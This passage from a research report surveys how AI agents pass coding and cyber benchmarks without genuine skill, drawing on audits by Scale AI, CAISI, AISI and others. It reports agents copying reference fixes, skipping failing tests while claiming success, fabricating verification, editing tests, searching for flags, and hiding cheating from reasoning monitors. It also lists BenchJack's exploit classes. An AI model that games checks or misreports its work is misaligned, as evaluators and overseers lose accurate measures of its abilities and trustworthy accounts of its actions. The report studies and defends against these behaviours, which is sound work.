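| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues suggest that the model had come to depend too heavily on the number format during training and may have been using number patterns. But grids of punctuation are also unfamiliar, so the model may read them less accurately. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test, since the grids would still look familiar. Beger and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

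### Who decides what was intended

Classifying the rules takes judgment, so one researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed disagreements. To check how much the results depended on the judge, four team members independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of judges agreed 85% of the time on average. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.70, higher than among the reviewers in Bean and colleagues' survey. This is decent agreement, but it leaves room for doubt about differences of a few points.

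A bigger problem is that "unintended" covers rules of very different quality. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete a magenta cell if it touched an empty region that reached the edge of the grid. The judges called this unintended because it works cell by cell, without using the idea of an enclosing shape. Yet an empty region connected to the edge is close to what a mathematician would mean by "outside", and the rule should work for enclosing shapes of any size. It is more like Millière and Rathkopf's unfamiliar but general method of addition than a trick with colour numbers.

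Other rules were clearly worse. In some puzzles, shapes overlap in a stack and the solver must find the bottom one. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box, presumably because the shapes on top hide some of the bottom shape's cells. This rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on all three test grids, but it would fail if a higher shape were full of holes. In this group of puzzles, 71% of the models' correct rules with text input were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across all concepts.

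Beger and colleagues say they regard unintended rules as different from the ones people were meant to find, not as mistakes. They argue that models need human concepts to generalise and to explain themselves in ways people can follow. Gemini's inside-and-outside rule is awkward to read, so the second reason applies to it, but the first probably doesn't. A researcher could test which rules generalise by drawing new grids on which the stated rule and the intended one give different answers, and by varying the size, colour and position of the objects. A rule that held up under those variations should count as an abstraction, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

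### Later models

All three models in the main study date from 2025, and Beger and colleagues did not test later ones on ConceptARC. The study's percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6.2 or competing models.

For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. The aim was to explain why the models failed, so the analysis provides less evidence about whether their successes came from the right ideas. ARC Prize later observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and used them to plan its moves.

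Some systems now test their rules before answering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that writes programs to transform the grids, tests them and revises its answers. Running a program on the demonstrations would catch o3's faulty rule about the smallest shapes, but not Gemini's rule about sizes and numbers, which fits every demonstration.

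A very high score makes it less likely that a model relied heavily on unintended rules. Beger and colleagues' percentages imply that when o3 worked on text puzzles without Python, its grid was right 97% of the time if it stated an intended rule, but only 61% of the time if it stated an unintended one. A model that used rules of that quality for many puzzles could hardly reach 95% with one attempt at each. This argument is rough because ARC-AGI-2 has different puzzles, ARC competitions have allowed two attempts at each, and a stronger model's unintended rules might be more dependable.

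Even a model that states the intended rule for every puzzle might have recognised the rules from similar puzzles in its training data rather than worked them out. ARC Prize (2025) found a sign of this when Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. ARC Prize concluded that models had seen a lot of ARC data and that this was helping them, though it could not tell how much.

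## Coding agents that pass without solving the task

A coding agent has more ways to pass without solving the task than a model given a grid puzzle. It works over many steps on a computer that may contain the solution, the tests or parts of the grader. The grader runs the agent's code instead of comparing an answer with a stored one, but it usually checks only the final code.

### How a coding benchmark grades a repair

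Many coding benchmarks follow the design of SWE-bench, released in 2023, which has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects (Willison, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, 2026). Each problem starts from a bug that someone reported on GitHub and a developer later fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. The agent receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change. The grader applies the change and runs two sets of hidden tests, all of which must pass. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is correctly fixed. The other set passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the agent has not broken anything else.

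Two later versions of SWE-bench became more important than the original. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and screened out faulty ones. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has longer tasks. Scale Labs lists 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects.

A coding agent can pass the tests without fully fixing the bug. Suppose users report that a function crashes on empty lists and on very long ones, but the tests try only an empty list. An agent that handles only empty lists will pass even though very long lists still crash the function. Another agent might pass by finding and copying the developer's own fix, which works but doesn't show that the agent could have repaired the bug itself. An agent might also write a correct repair and fail because the tests call a function by a name that wasn't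 in the report.

### Auditing the passes

To find out how agents had earned their passes, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 transcripts of passing attempts from five benchmarks. A transcript records everything the agent wrote and did, and US government evaluators have also reviewed such logs from their cyber tests. Luo and colleagues work at Scale AI, so they were partly auditing their own company's benchmark. They gave each pass one of three labels:

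- A legitimate pass reflects the ability that the task is meant to test. This is the default label.
- An unearned pass got full credit although the agent did not properly do the task, but there isn't enough evidence that it deliberately exploited the evaluation.
- A violation is an unearned pass for which the transcript shows three things: a concrete way of bypassing the evaluation or misrepresenting the work, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

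In one violation on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 searched the project's version history, found the change that had originally solved the problem, and submitted a nearly line-for-line copy. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 saw a test fail because of its own change, ran a narrower set of tests that skipped the failing one, and declared that the tests had passed. Another pass was unearned but was not a violation. An agent was answering a question about a ranked list of artworks, and the web page returned only the list's introduction. The agent still stated an artwork's position on the list and said that it had verified everything. It probably fabricated this, but nothing showed that the false claims were aimed at the grader or had caused the pass.

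The labelling had four steps:

1. A program scanned the transcript for warning signs, such as searches of the version history, visits to outside websites and use of files that the grader depends on. If the agent had searched the history, the program compared what it saw with what it submitted.
2. A language model read the transcript, the warnings, the grader's output and the submission, and chose a label. It judged every transcript, including those with no warnings.
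3. A second judge argued the other way. If the first judge had called the pass legitimate, the second looked for a violation without knowing the first verdict. If the first had called it unearned, the second saw the verdict and the reasons and tested whether the evidence held up.
4. When the two disagreed, a different model made the final decision.

Disagreements changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

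Two of the researchers also labelled 39 transcripts independently. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases, or 87%, but their kappa was only 0.25. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The researchers' 87% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.25 because they used one label for nearly every transcript, which would produce about 83% agreement by chance. The same researcher was harsher in every disagreement, so the counts can be worked out. The published figures imply that both researchers called 33 of the passes unearned, both called one legitimate, and they split on the other five.

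The low kappa is therefore largely due to the lopsided sample, which also weakens the check on the AI judges. With all three labels, the researchers agreed with each other on 31 transcripts (a kappa of 0.54), and the judges matched them on all 31. Only one of those was a legitimate pass, so the check is decent evidence that the judges can distinguish violations from other unearned passes, but almost no evidence of how often they would mislabel a legitimate pass.

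### From 24% to 73%, then to 11%

The table shows the results for SWE-bench Pro. The last column counts only matched tasks, those that both of the company's earlier models passed. For the newest model, it counts only the matched tasks that model also passed. The other columns cover every task in the sample.

| | Tasks tried | Passed | Violations | Other unearned | Remaining passes | Violations on matched tasks |
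|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 | 12 of 49 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 | 2 of 104 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 | 71 of 104 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 | 0 of 96 (0%) |

These samples are small, but the changes are too large to be luck. The 95% interval is 60% to 84% for Fable 5 and 4% to 25% for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and the others had one. A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt was a violation, so the extra attempts should have raised the figure for Opus 4.7. The increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may therefore be larger than it looks.

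The fall from 73% to 11% has a different problem. If Fable 5 copies the fix for a bug and Fable 5.1 tries to repair the same bug honestly and fails, the task disappears from Fable 5.1's denominator. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the matched tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. A fairer comparison uses only the 36 tasks that both models passed:

- Fable 5, all matched tasks: 36 ÷ 49 = 73%
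- Fable 5, tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed: 24 ÷ 36 = 67%
- Fable 5.1, the same tasks: 4 ÷ 36 = 11%

The change in denominator therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 62-point fall. The same figures show that Fable 5.1 passed without a violation on at least 20 tasks where Fable 5 had committed one.

Another solution is to divide the number of passes without violations by the number of tasks tried. Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36, so the ordinary score makes the newer model look much worse. Excluding passes with violations leaves Fable 5 with 13 and Fable 5.1 with 32. This reverses the ranking, although Fable 5 might have been able to repair some of the bugs whose fixes it copied. Removing flagged passes can also change estimates based on these scores, such as how long a task an agent can complete.

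None of the figures in the table are good estimates of ordinary scores on SWE-bench Pro. Both earlier OpenAI models passed all 104 of their tasks, which suggests that Luo and colleagues drew that sample from tasks these models were known to pass.

The results for GPT-5.1 Codex also show why the violation rate shouldn't be reported alone. Only 2% of its passes were violations, but another 28% were unearned. Luo and colleagues call the total share of unearned passes, including violations, the integrity gap, and recommend publishing it next to the score.

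### The model and its environment

An agent can copy a fix from the version history only if it has access to that history, so even a model that would copy at every opportunity would have no such violations in a sealed environment. Luo and colleagues worked with existing transcripts, so they could not give every model the same access to the history and the internet. They also note that the software around the agents differed between companies.

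Fable 5's violation rate varied widely between benchmarks. It had violations on 73% of the matched tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 10% in a benchmark of writing tests, 1% in Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), and none of 295 in MCP Atlas (tool use). The same model's rate can be high or low depending on which ways to pass without solving the task are available and how much easier they are than the task itself.

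Most of the recent fall in violations came from agents copying reference solutions less often. Across the five benchmarks, these violations fell from 33 to 7 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and from 84 to 1 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because a change in the environment could have had the same effect. The evidence that the model itself changed is somewhat stronger for OpenAI, because violations on Terminal-Bench also fell, from 10 of 78 tasks to none of 68. Fable 5.1 did no better than Fable 5 there, with 2 violations on 67 tasks compared with 1. A researcher could separate the two causes by running the old and new models in identical environments, once with the solutions accessible and once without.

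Some evaluators had already blocked the obvious ways for an agent to look up the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running evaluations without internet access and with all code history after the bug report removed. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the history from the agent and blocking GitHub's addresses. It also warns that the benchmark's official software images may still allow the same exploits. Published SWE-bench Pro scores for the same model can therefore come from evaluations with different safeguards.

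### Closing a route and checking again

Luo and colleagues also tried to repair three tasks, two from SWE-bench Pro and one from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Their repair cycle has four stages:

1. Find the route that the agent used and block it with the smallest change that works.
2. Rebuild the task and replay the recorded exploit. It should now fail, while the reference solution should still pass.
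3. Give the repaired task to agents for fresh attempts.
4. Judge any new passes by the same standard as before.

A replay repeats the agent's old actions exactly, so it doesn't test whether a real agent would look for another route after finding one blocked. Many maintainers would still stop after the second stage.

On one SWE-bench Pro task, the repair blocked the version history and the replay failed as intended, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine. In one of seven fresh attempts, a model found and read it. After the researchers removed the copy, two models made further attempts. None of these attempts reached the protected material, and one passed legitimately.

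On the other SWE-bench Pro task, the researchers had to find which part of the set-up controlled the agent's access to the original fix. A configuration file also identified the fix, but the benchmark software never used that part of the file, so editing it would have had no effect. After a repair to the environment itself, new attempts passed legitimately.

The third task asked agents to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had each downloaded an existing description from a different place, so the researchers cut off internet access entirely rather than block one address. Each model then got three new attempts. Only one of the nine passed, with a legitimate solution by Fable 5, so the original passes were very little evidence that the models could do the task.

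Fresh attempts can also miss a remaining route. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding it, eight attempts in a row will all miss it about 29% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that no agent reached the protected material in the attempts they made.

### Scanning for flaws with BenchJack

Auditing transcripts finds a flaw only after an agent has exploited it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to look for flaws before anyone uses the benchmark. The agent maps how the grading works, searches for known types of flaw, and builds an exploit to show that the flaws matter. The exploit must use the benchmark's official set-up and rely only on the information and actions available to a model under test.

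BenchJack looks for eight classes of flaw:

- poor isolation between the agent and the grader
- answers that the agent can reach during the test
- a grader that runs code supplied by the agent
- a judge model that follows instructions hidden in the answer
- weak matching of text
- gaps in the grading logic
- a grader that trusts results the agent could have altered
- unnecessary permissions

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, its exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

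That result shows which shortcuts are available, but not whether models use them. BenchJack could pass almost all of Terminal-Bench by cheating, but in Luo and colleagues' audit of version 2.1, no model had violations on more than 13% of its matched tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, BenchJack's exploit relied on weak isolation and altered results, while the agents in the audit mostly copied existing solutions. A maintainer would want both methods, because a scan can find flaws that no agent has used yet and an audit shows which flaws are already distorting scores.

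Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch the flaws. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, the number of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the patched benchmarks. Three rounds of patching and searching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. Patching did little for SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment.

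### Tasks with no honest way to pass

It is usually hard to judge whether a coding agent passed a test honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, if a function should return 4, the altered test might require 5, or both 4 and 5. The prompt included instructions to follow the written task over the tests and to stop and report a flawed test, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules.

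Zhong and colleagues altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. Agents could read and edit the tests, which they can't do in the normal SWE-bench. With one altered value per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the puzzles. With two contradictory tests, it passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

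Small changes to the set-up mattered a great deal:

- On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one.
- On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, an option to stop and ask for a human reduced its rate from 54% to 9%.
- Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero, but agents then did worse on the ordinary tasks as well.

These models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current agents. ImpossibleBench also observes agents only in a rather artificial situation, where they can't pass without cheating. An agent that cheats there might always work honestly when honest work can pass. When only one value in a test has been changed, an agent might also conclude that the test shows what the user wants. The prompt forbids acting on that conclusion, but a human programmer might well make the same mistake.

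Every pass is known to break the rules, so the transcripts can be used to test AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Opus 4 accepted an agent's excuse that it was keeping the code compatible with older versions. Luo and colleagues used newer judges, along with a program that searches for suspicious actions regardless of what the agent says. Their violation counts could still be too low, especially for violations less obvious than copying a published fix.

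### Optional shortcuts

In ordinary work, an agent can usually either solve the task honestly or take a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes both options in three machine-learning tasks. In each, the agent builds a model that predicts a number or a category from a table of data, and tries to improve its score on a public test. A planted shortcut raises that score but doesn't help on a second, hidden test, so a large gap between the two scores suggests that the agent used the shortcut.

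In one task, each row comes from a named source, such as a particular device:

value to predict = part that depends on the measurements + fixed offset for that device + noise

An honest model can learn the first part. The same devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can also recover each device's offset by looking up its average. This lookup doesn't help on the hidden test, which uses new devices. In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

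Two AI judges classified the submissions of seven agents, using the transcripts and both scores. They found 57.1% of runs used a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did, the rate was 46.8%. The judges agreed 93.6% of the time overall (kappa 0.87), but their kappa was only 0.52 on the coin-flip task.

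Whether all of this counts as cheating is debatable. In half the runs, the prompt included a request for a high public score but no mention of working on new data. Using a device's past readings is sensible if the model will only be used on the same devices. The other half of the runs provide better evidence of cheating, because their prompt included an explicit warning against overlapping sources and duplicates. The rate was 54.0% with this warning and 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, but four agents showed no significant change and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose.

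These results can't be ranked against each other because each percentage is a share of something different. The 73% for Fable 5 is a share of the tasks it had passed, the 76% for GPT-5 is a share of tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, and the 57% is a share of all runs on tasks built to contain bait. Only the first figure concerns a benchmark that developers were using to report progress.

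### Which coding benchmarks to trust in late 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for two reasons. The first was that many tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description did not mention. The roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model would be unlikely to score much above 84% without prior knowledge of the problems. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

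The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some of them. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of these, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description did not. The project had added that setting only in a later version. Sealing the environment, as Epoch AI does, can't remove what a model has already memorized.

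OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the total. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, a fault that reviewers found in 4% to 9% of the benchmark. On others, models may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the original solution.

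No coding benchmark had really earned general trust by the end of 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that many leaderboards don't deserve it, and that each should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of its tasks.

Terminal-Bench remained in use, but in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) accepted only 42.2% of 180 passes on it and 22.6% of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam. They accepted a pass only if it survived regrading, came from traceable work, involved no serious false claim by the agent and held up over five repeated runs. Most rejected passes were not necessarily dishonest. On Terminal-Bench, passes were rejected mainly because results changed between runs.

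*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* names DeepSWE, ProgramBench and ITBench-AA as likely successors to the SWE-bench family. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes another new benchmark, which goes beyond passing tests and grades whether code is good enough to merge into a real project. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Stricter grading should catch more incomplete repairs, but it won't reveal whether an agent copied a good repair instead of writing it.

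ProgramBench does more to prevent the shortcuts that agents used on SWE-bench Pro. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent gets a working program that it can run but not read, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. It works without internet access, the original source code or the version history. Vetto's version has 50 tasks with extra checks for fairness and exploitable flaws. The programs still come from public projects, so a model may have seen their source code in training.

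## Cyber tests passed by routes outside the rules

Searching a computer for secrets is suspicious in a coding test, but it is often the task in a hacking test. The rules of a hacking test limit which systems the agent may attack and what information it may use. An agent that breaks those rules can get full marks without showing the skill the test is meant to measure.

### Capture-the-flag tests

Most of these tests follow the format of capture-the-flag competitions for human hackers. The agent gets access to a program, a website or some encrypted data with a weakness. Exploiting the weakness reveals a secret string of characters, called the flag. The grader only has to compare the submitted string with the stored one, so the tests are cheap to run and easy to score.

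Governments use cyber tests in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do or enable serious harm and inform decisions about release and safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023, with cyber attacks among the risks it tests for, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives agents access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what an attacker could do with the model.

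Even when an agent solves a cyber test as intended, its score is indirect evidence of whether it could carry out real attacks. AISI's test environments have lacked active defences, and agents have not been penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, could attack well-defended systems. A score is much weaker evidence if the agent found the flag in someone else's published solution.

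### What CAISI found in its logs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US government. In December 2025 it published a review of old transcripts from its coding and cyber tests. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, say that a model cheats when it solves a task through a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how its makers built it, so that the result is no longer a valid measurement. They distinguish two kinds:

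- In solution contamination, the agent gets hold of information that improperly gives away the solution. Copying a fix from a project's version history is an example.
- In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task, for instance by writing code that works only on the values in the tests.

Three AI reviewers with access to the intended solution scored each transcript, a method described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People then checked every case in which cheating appeared to have worked.

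| Benchmark | What agents did | Kind of cheating | Share of logs (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without the intended exploit | Grader gaming | 4.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |

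Most of these rates come from a few transcripts. Cybench is a public set of 40 challenges from past competitions, and many of the challenges have solutions online. CAISI found four successful cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. The two SWE-bench rates come from two and five transcripts, respectively.

The rates are also shares of all logs, including those of failed attempts. The four Cybench cases were 0.3% of the Cybench logs, so there were about 1,300 logs in total. If the models had solved the task in a fifth of those, about 1.5% of their passes would have come from cheating, which is still low but five times the published rate.

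Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one part of the review tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and no guess was right. Some agents edited their own copy of the software they were supposed to attack, apparently to weaken the real target. This never worked either, so neither tactic inflated a score.

### Why crashing a server isn't enough

In CVE-Bench, agents must exploit particular vulnerabilities listed in a public catalogue. The grader checks only whether an agent has caused a specified effect on a test server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding.

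In one task, the model was meant to exploit a vulnerability by sending a specially written request that would put the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and passed. Flooding would also have brought down a server without the vulnerability, so passing didn't show that GPT-4o could exploit it. An evaluator could confirm this by fixing the vulnerability and repeating the attack, since an attack that relied on the vulnerability should then fail. The difference matters for judging risk because almost anyone can overload a small server, while someone who can exploit vulnerabilities may also be able to steal data or take control of a machine.

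The internal version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks in this analysis, and several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. The 4.8% therefore mainly reflects flaws in those tasks.

CAISI's instructions were partly to blame for agents passing by unintended routes. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the CVE-Bench prompt did not tell agents to use the specified vulnerability, and that the Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up flags. Under the new rules, an agent that crashes the server with a generic attack fails the task.

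The old rules were also too strict in barring agents from looking up any more information, since human researchers would normally download the target's source code and study it. CAISI runs its coding tests entirely offline but lets agents in cyber tests install software packages and visit approved websites. Cutting off the internet completely in cyber tests would remove most chances to find a published solution, but it would also remove reference material that a real attacker would have.

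### Clean passes and hidden ability

Newer models with built-in web search cheated far more often. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. In the first condition, the prompt did not forbid looking up answers. Models cheated in 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%), nearly always by searching the web for the solution.

Kouremetis and colleagues contrast their cheating rate, a share of passes, with CAISI's 0.3%, which is a share of all logs. As a share of all attempts, their rate is 15% (78 of 506), still about 50 times CAISI's. Their models were newer and had search tools, and their criteria for cheating were broader. They counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the challenge by name, even if the search turned up nothing useful, so some of the 78 may have been honest solutions.

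However, web access can raise scores. In *CTFusion* (2026), an agent scored 12.6% on another set of challenges without web access and 24.1% with it. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source.

Kouremetis and colleagues then repeated their test with two versions of a rule against cheating. In the standard version, they told agents to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the flag or solution. In the severe version, they listed the banned actions and threatened automatic failure. The table shows how many challenges the models passed and, in brackets, how many of those passes showed no sign of cheating.

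| | No rule | Standard rule | Severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 210 (132) | 204 (174) | 185 (174) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |

The total for the standard rule covers 21 models, because one run failed for technical reasons.

GPT-5.4's score of ten was close to what it could do without cheating, because it solved nine challenges cleanly once it had been told not to look up the answers. Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated the score fivefold, since only two of the ten original passes were clean. But like Model C in the reading-test example, GPT-5.4 used a shortcut mostly on items it could have solved anyway.

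The researchers recommend reporting the solve rate, the share of tasks with clean passes. Claude Opus 4.8 had clean passes on 8 of the 23 challenges, compared with 20 passes under the standard rule. The same adjustment put Fable 5.1 ahead of Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro. But the solve rate counts every cheated pass as a failure, which might make a dangerous model look safe. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, that could be a worse mistake than an inflated score. An evaluator should treat a cheated pass as a missing result and run the task again after closing the route the model used to cheat.

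Each model ran only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance could change a model's total by about four challenges. The rise from 8 to 20 is much larger than that. Opus 4.8's fall to 14 under the severe rule is also slightly larger, so the warning may have led it to avoid some legitimate methods.

A rule in the prompt also doesn't prevent all cheating. Under the severe rule, eight models still produced 11 cheated passes between them. Attempts involving a web search fell from 161 to 25, but attempts to get the answer from the test's own computer systems rose from 15 to 20.

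Developers don't seem to have been checking for this. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at the published reports of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the four companies in their study that test cyber capabilities. By July 2026, none had reported auditing its cyber results for cheating.

### Attempts in the UK tests

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI counted five models' attempts to cheat, rather than their successes, on capture-the-flag tasks with set limits. All five tried to cheat without being prompted. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the evaluation software for answers.

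The rates come from 475 runs of each model, as reported in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With this many runs, each rate has a margin of error of two to three points. GPT-5.4 probably cheated more often than Mythos Preview, but the three OpenAI models' rates are too close to rank.

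An AI monitor found the attempts by reading each model's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many attempts it missed by testing it on cheating that people had identified. AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. This description is reasonable if false alarms are rare, since each one would raise a rate.

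These percentages should not be subtracted from a model's score, because an agent might search for a published solution, find nothing and fail, or give up the search and solve the task properly. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the results. It can't guarantee this, because reviewers can also miss cheating.

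AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat either more or less. It suggests that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, matter a great deal. AISI tested only five models from two companies, so it could have detected only a strong trend, but Kouremetis and colleagues also found no systematic relationship among their 22 models. By contrast, CAISI notes in the *Background* to its log review that more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench. The difference may arise because even a stronger model couldn't solve ImpossibleBench's tasks without cheating.

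### Two definitions of cheating

AISI defines cheating as trying to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit, using an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. The attempt counts even if it fails. CAISI's definition covers only cases where the agent solves the task, but the agent need not break a stated rule. CAISI argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

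An agent that unsuccessfully attacks the evaluation software has cheated by AISI's definition but not by CAISI's. GPT-4o cheated by CAISI's definition when it flooded the server, even though the prompt had not ruled this out. Whether it cheated by AISI's definition would depend on whether flooding the target was within the scope of the task.

CAISI's definition is better for correcting a score, while AISI's is better for predicting whether a model will stay within its limits when someone relies on it. Neither requires an intention to deceive, so both are broader than Luo and colleagues' definition of a violation, which involves a knowing choice. These differences can determine a result. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

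### Why asking the model is not enough

The simplest way to look for cheating is to ask the model afterwards whether it did anything suspicious or forbidden. When AISI tried this, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said it was permitted, and they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

A monitor that relied on models admitting wrongdoing would therefore miss most cases. An admission is still a good reason to look at a transcript, but a denial is weak evidence that the model followed the rules. Asking the model what it did, and separately whether that was allowed, would help because a model that misunderstands the rules can still describe its actions accurately.

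A monitor could instead read the reasoning that a model writes while it works, but AISI found that the cheating often didn't show up there. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87%, because it decides for itself how much to write before each action.

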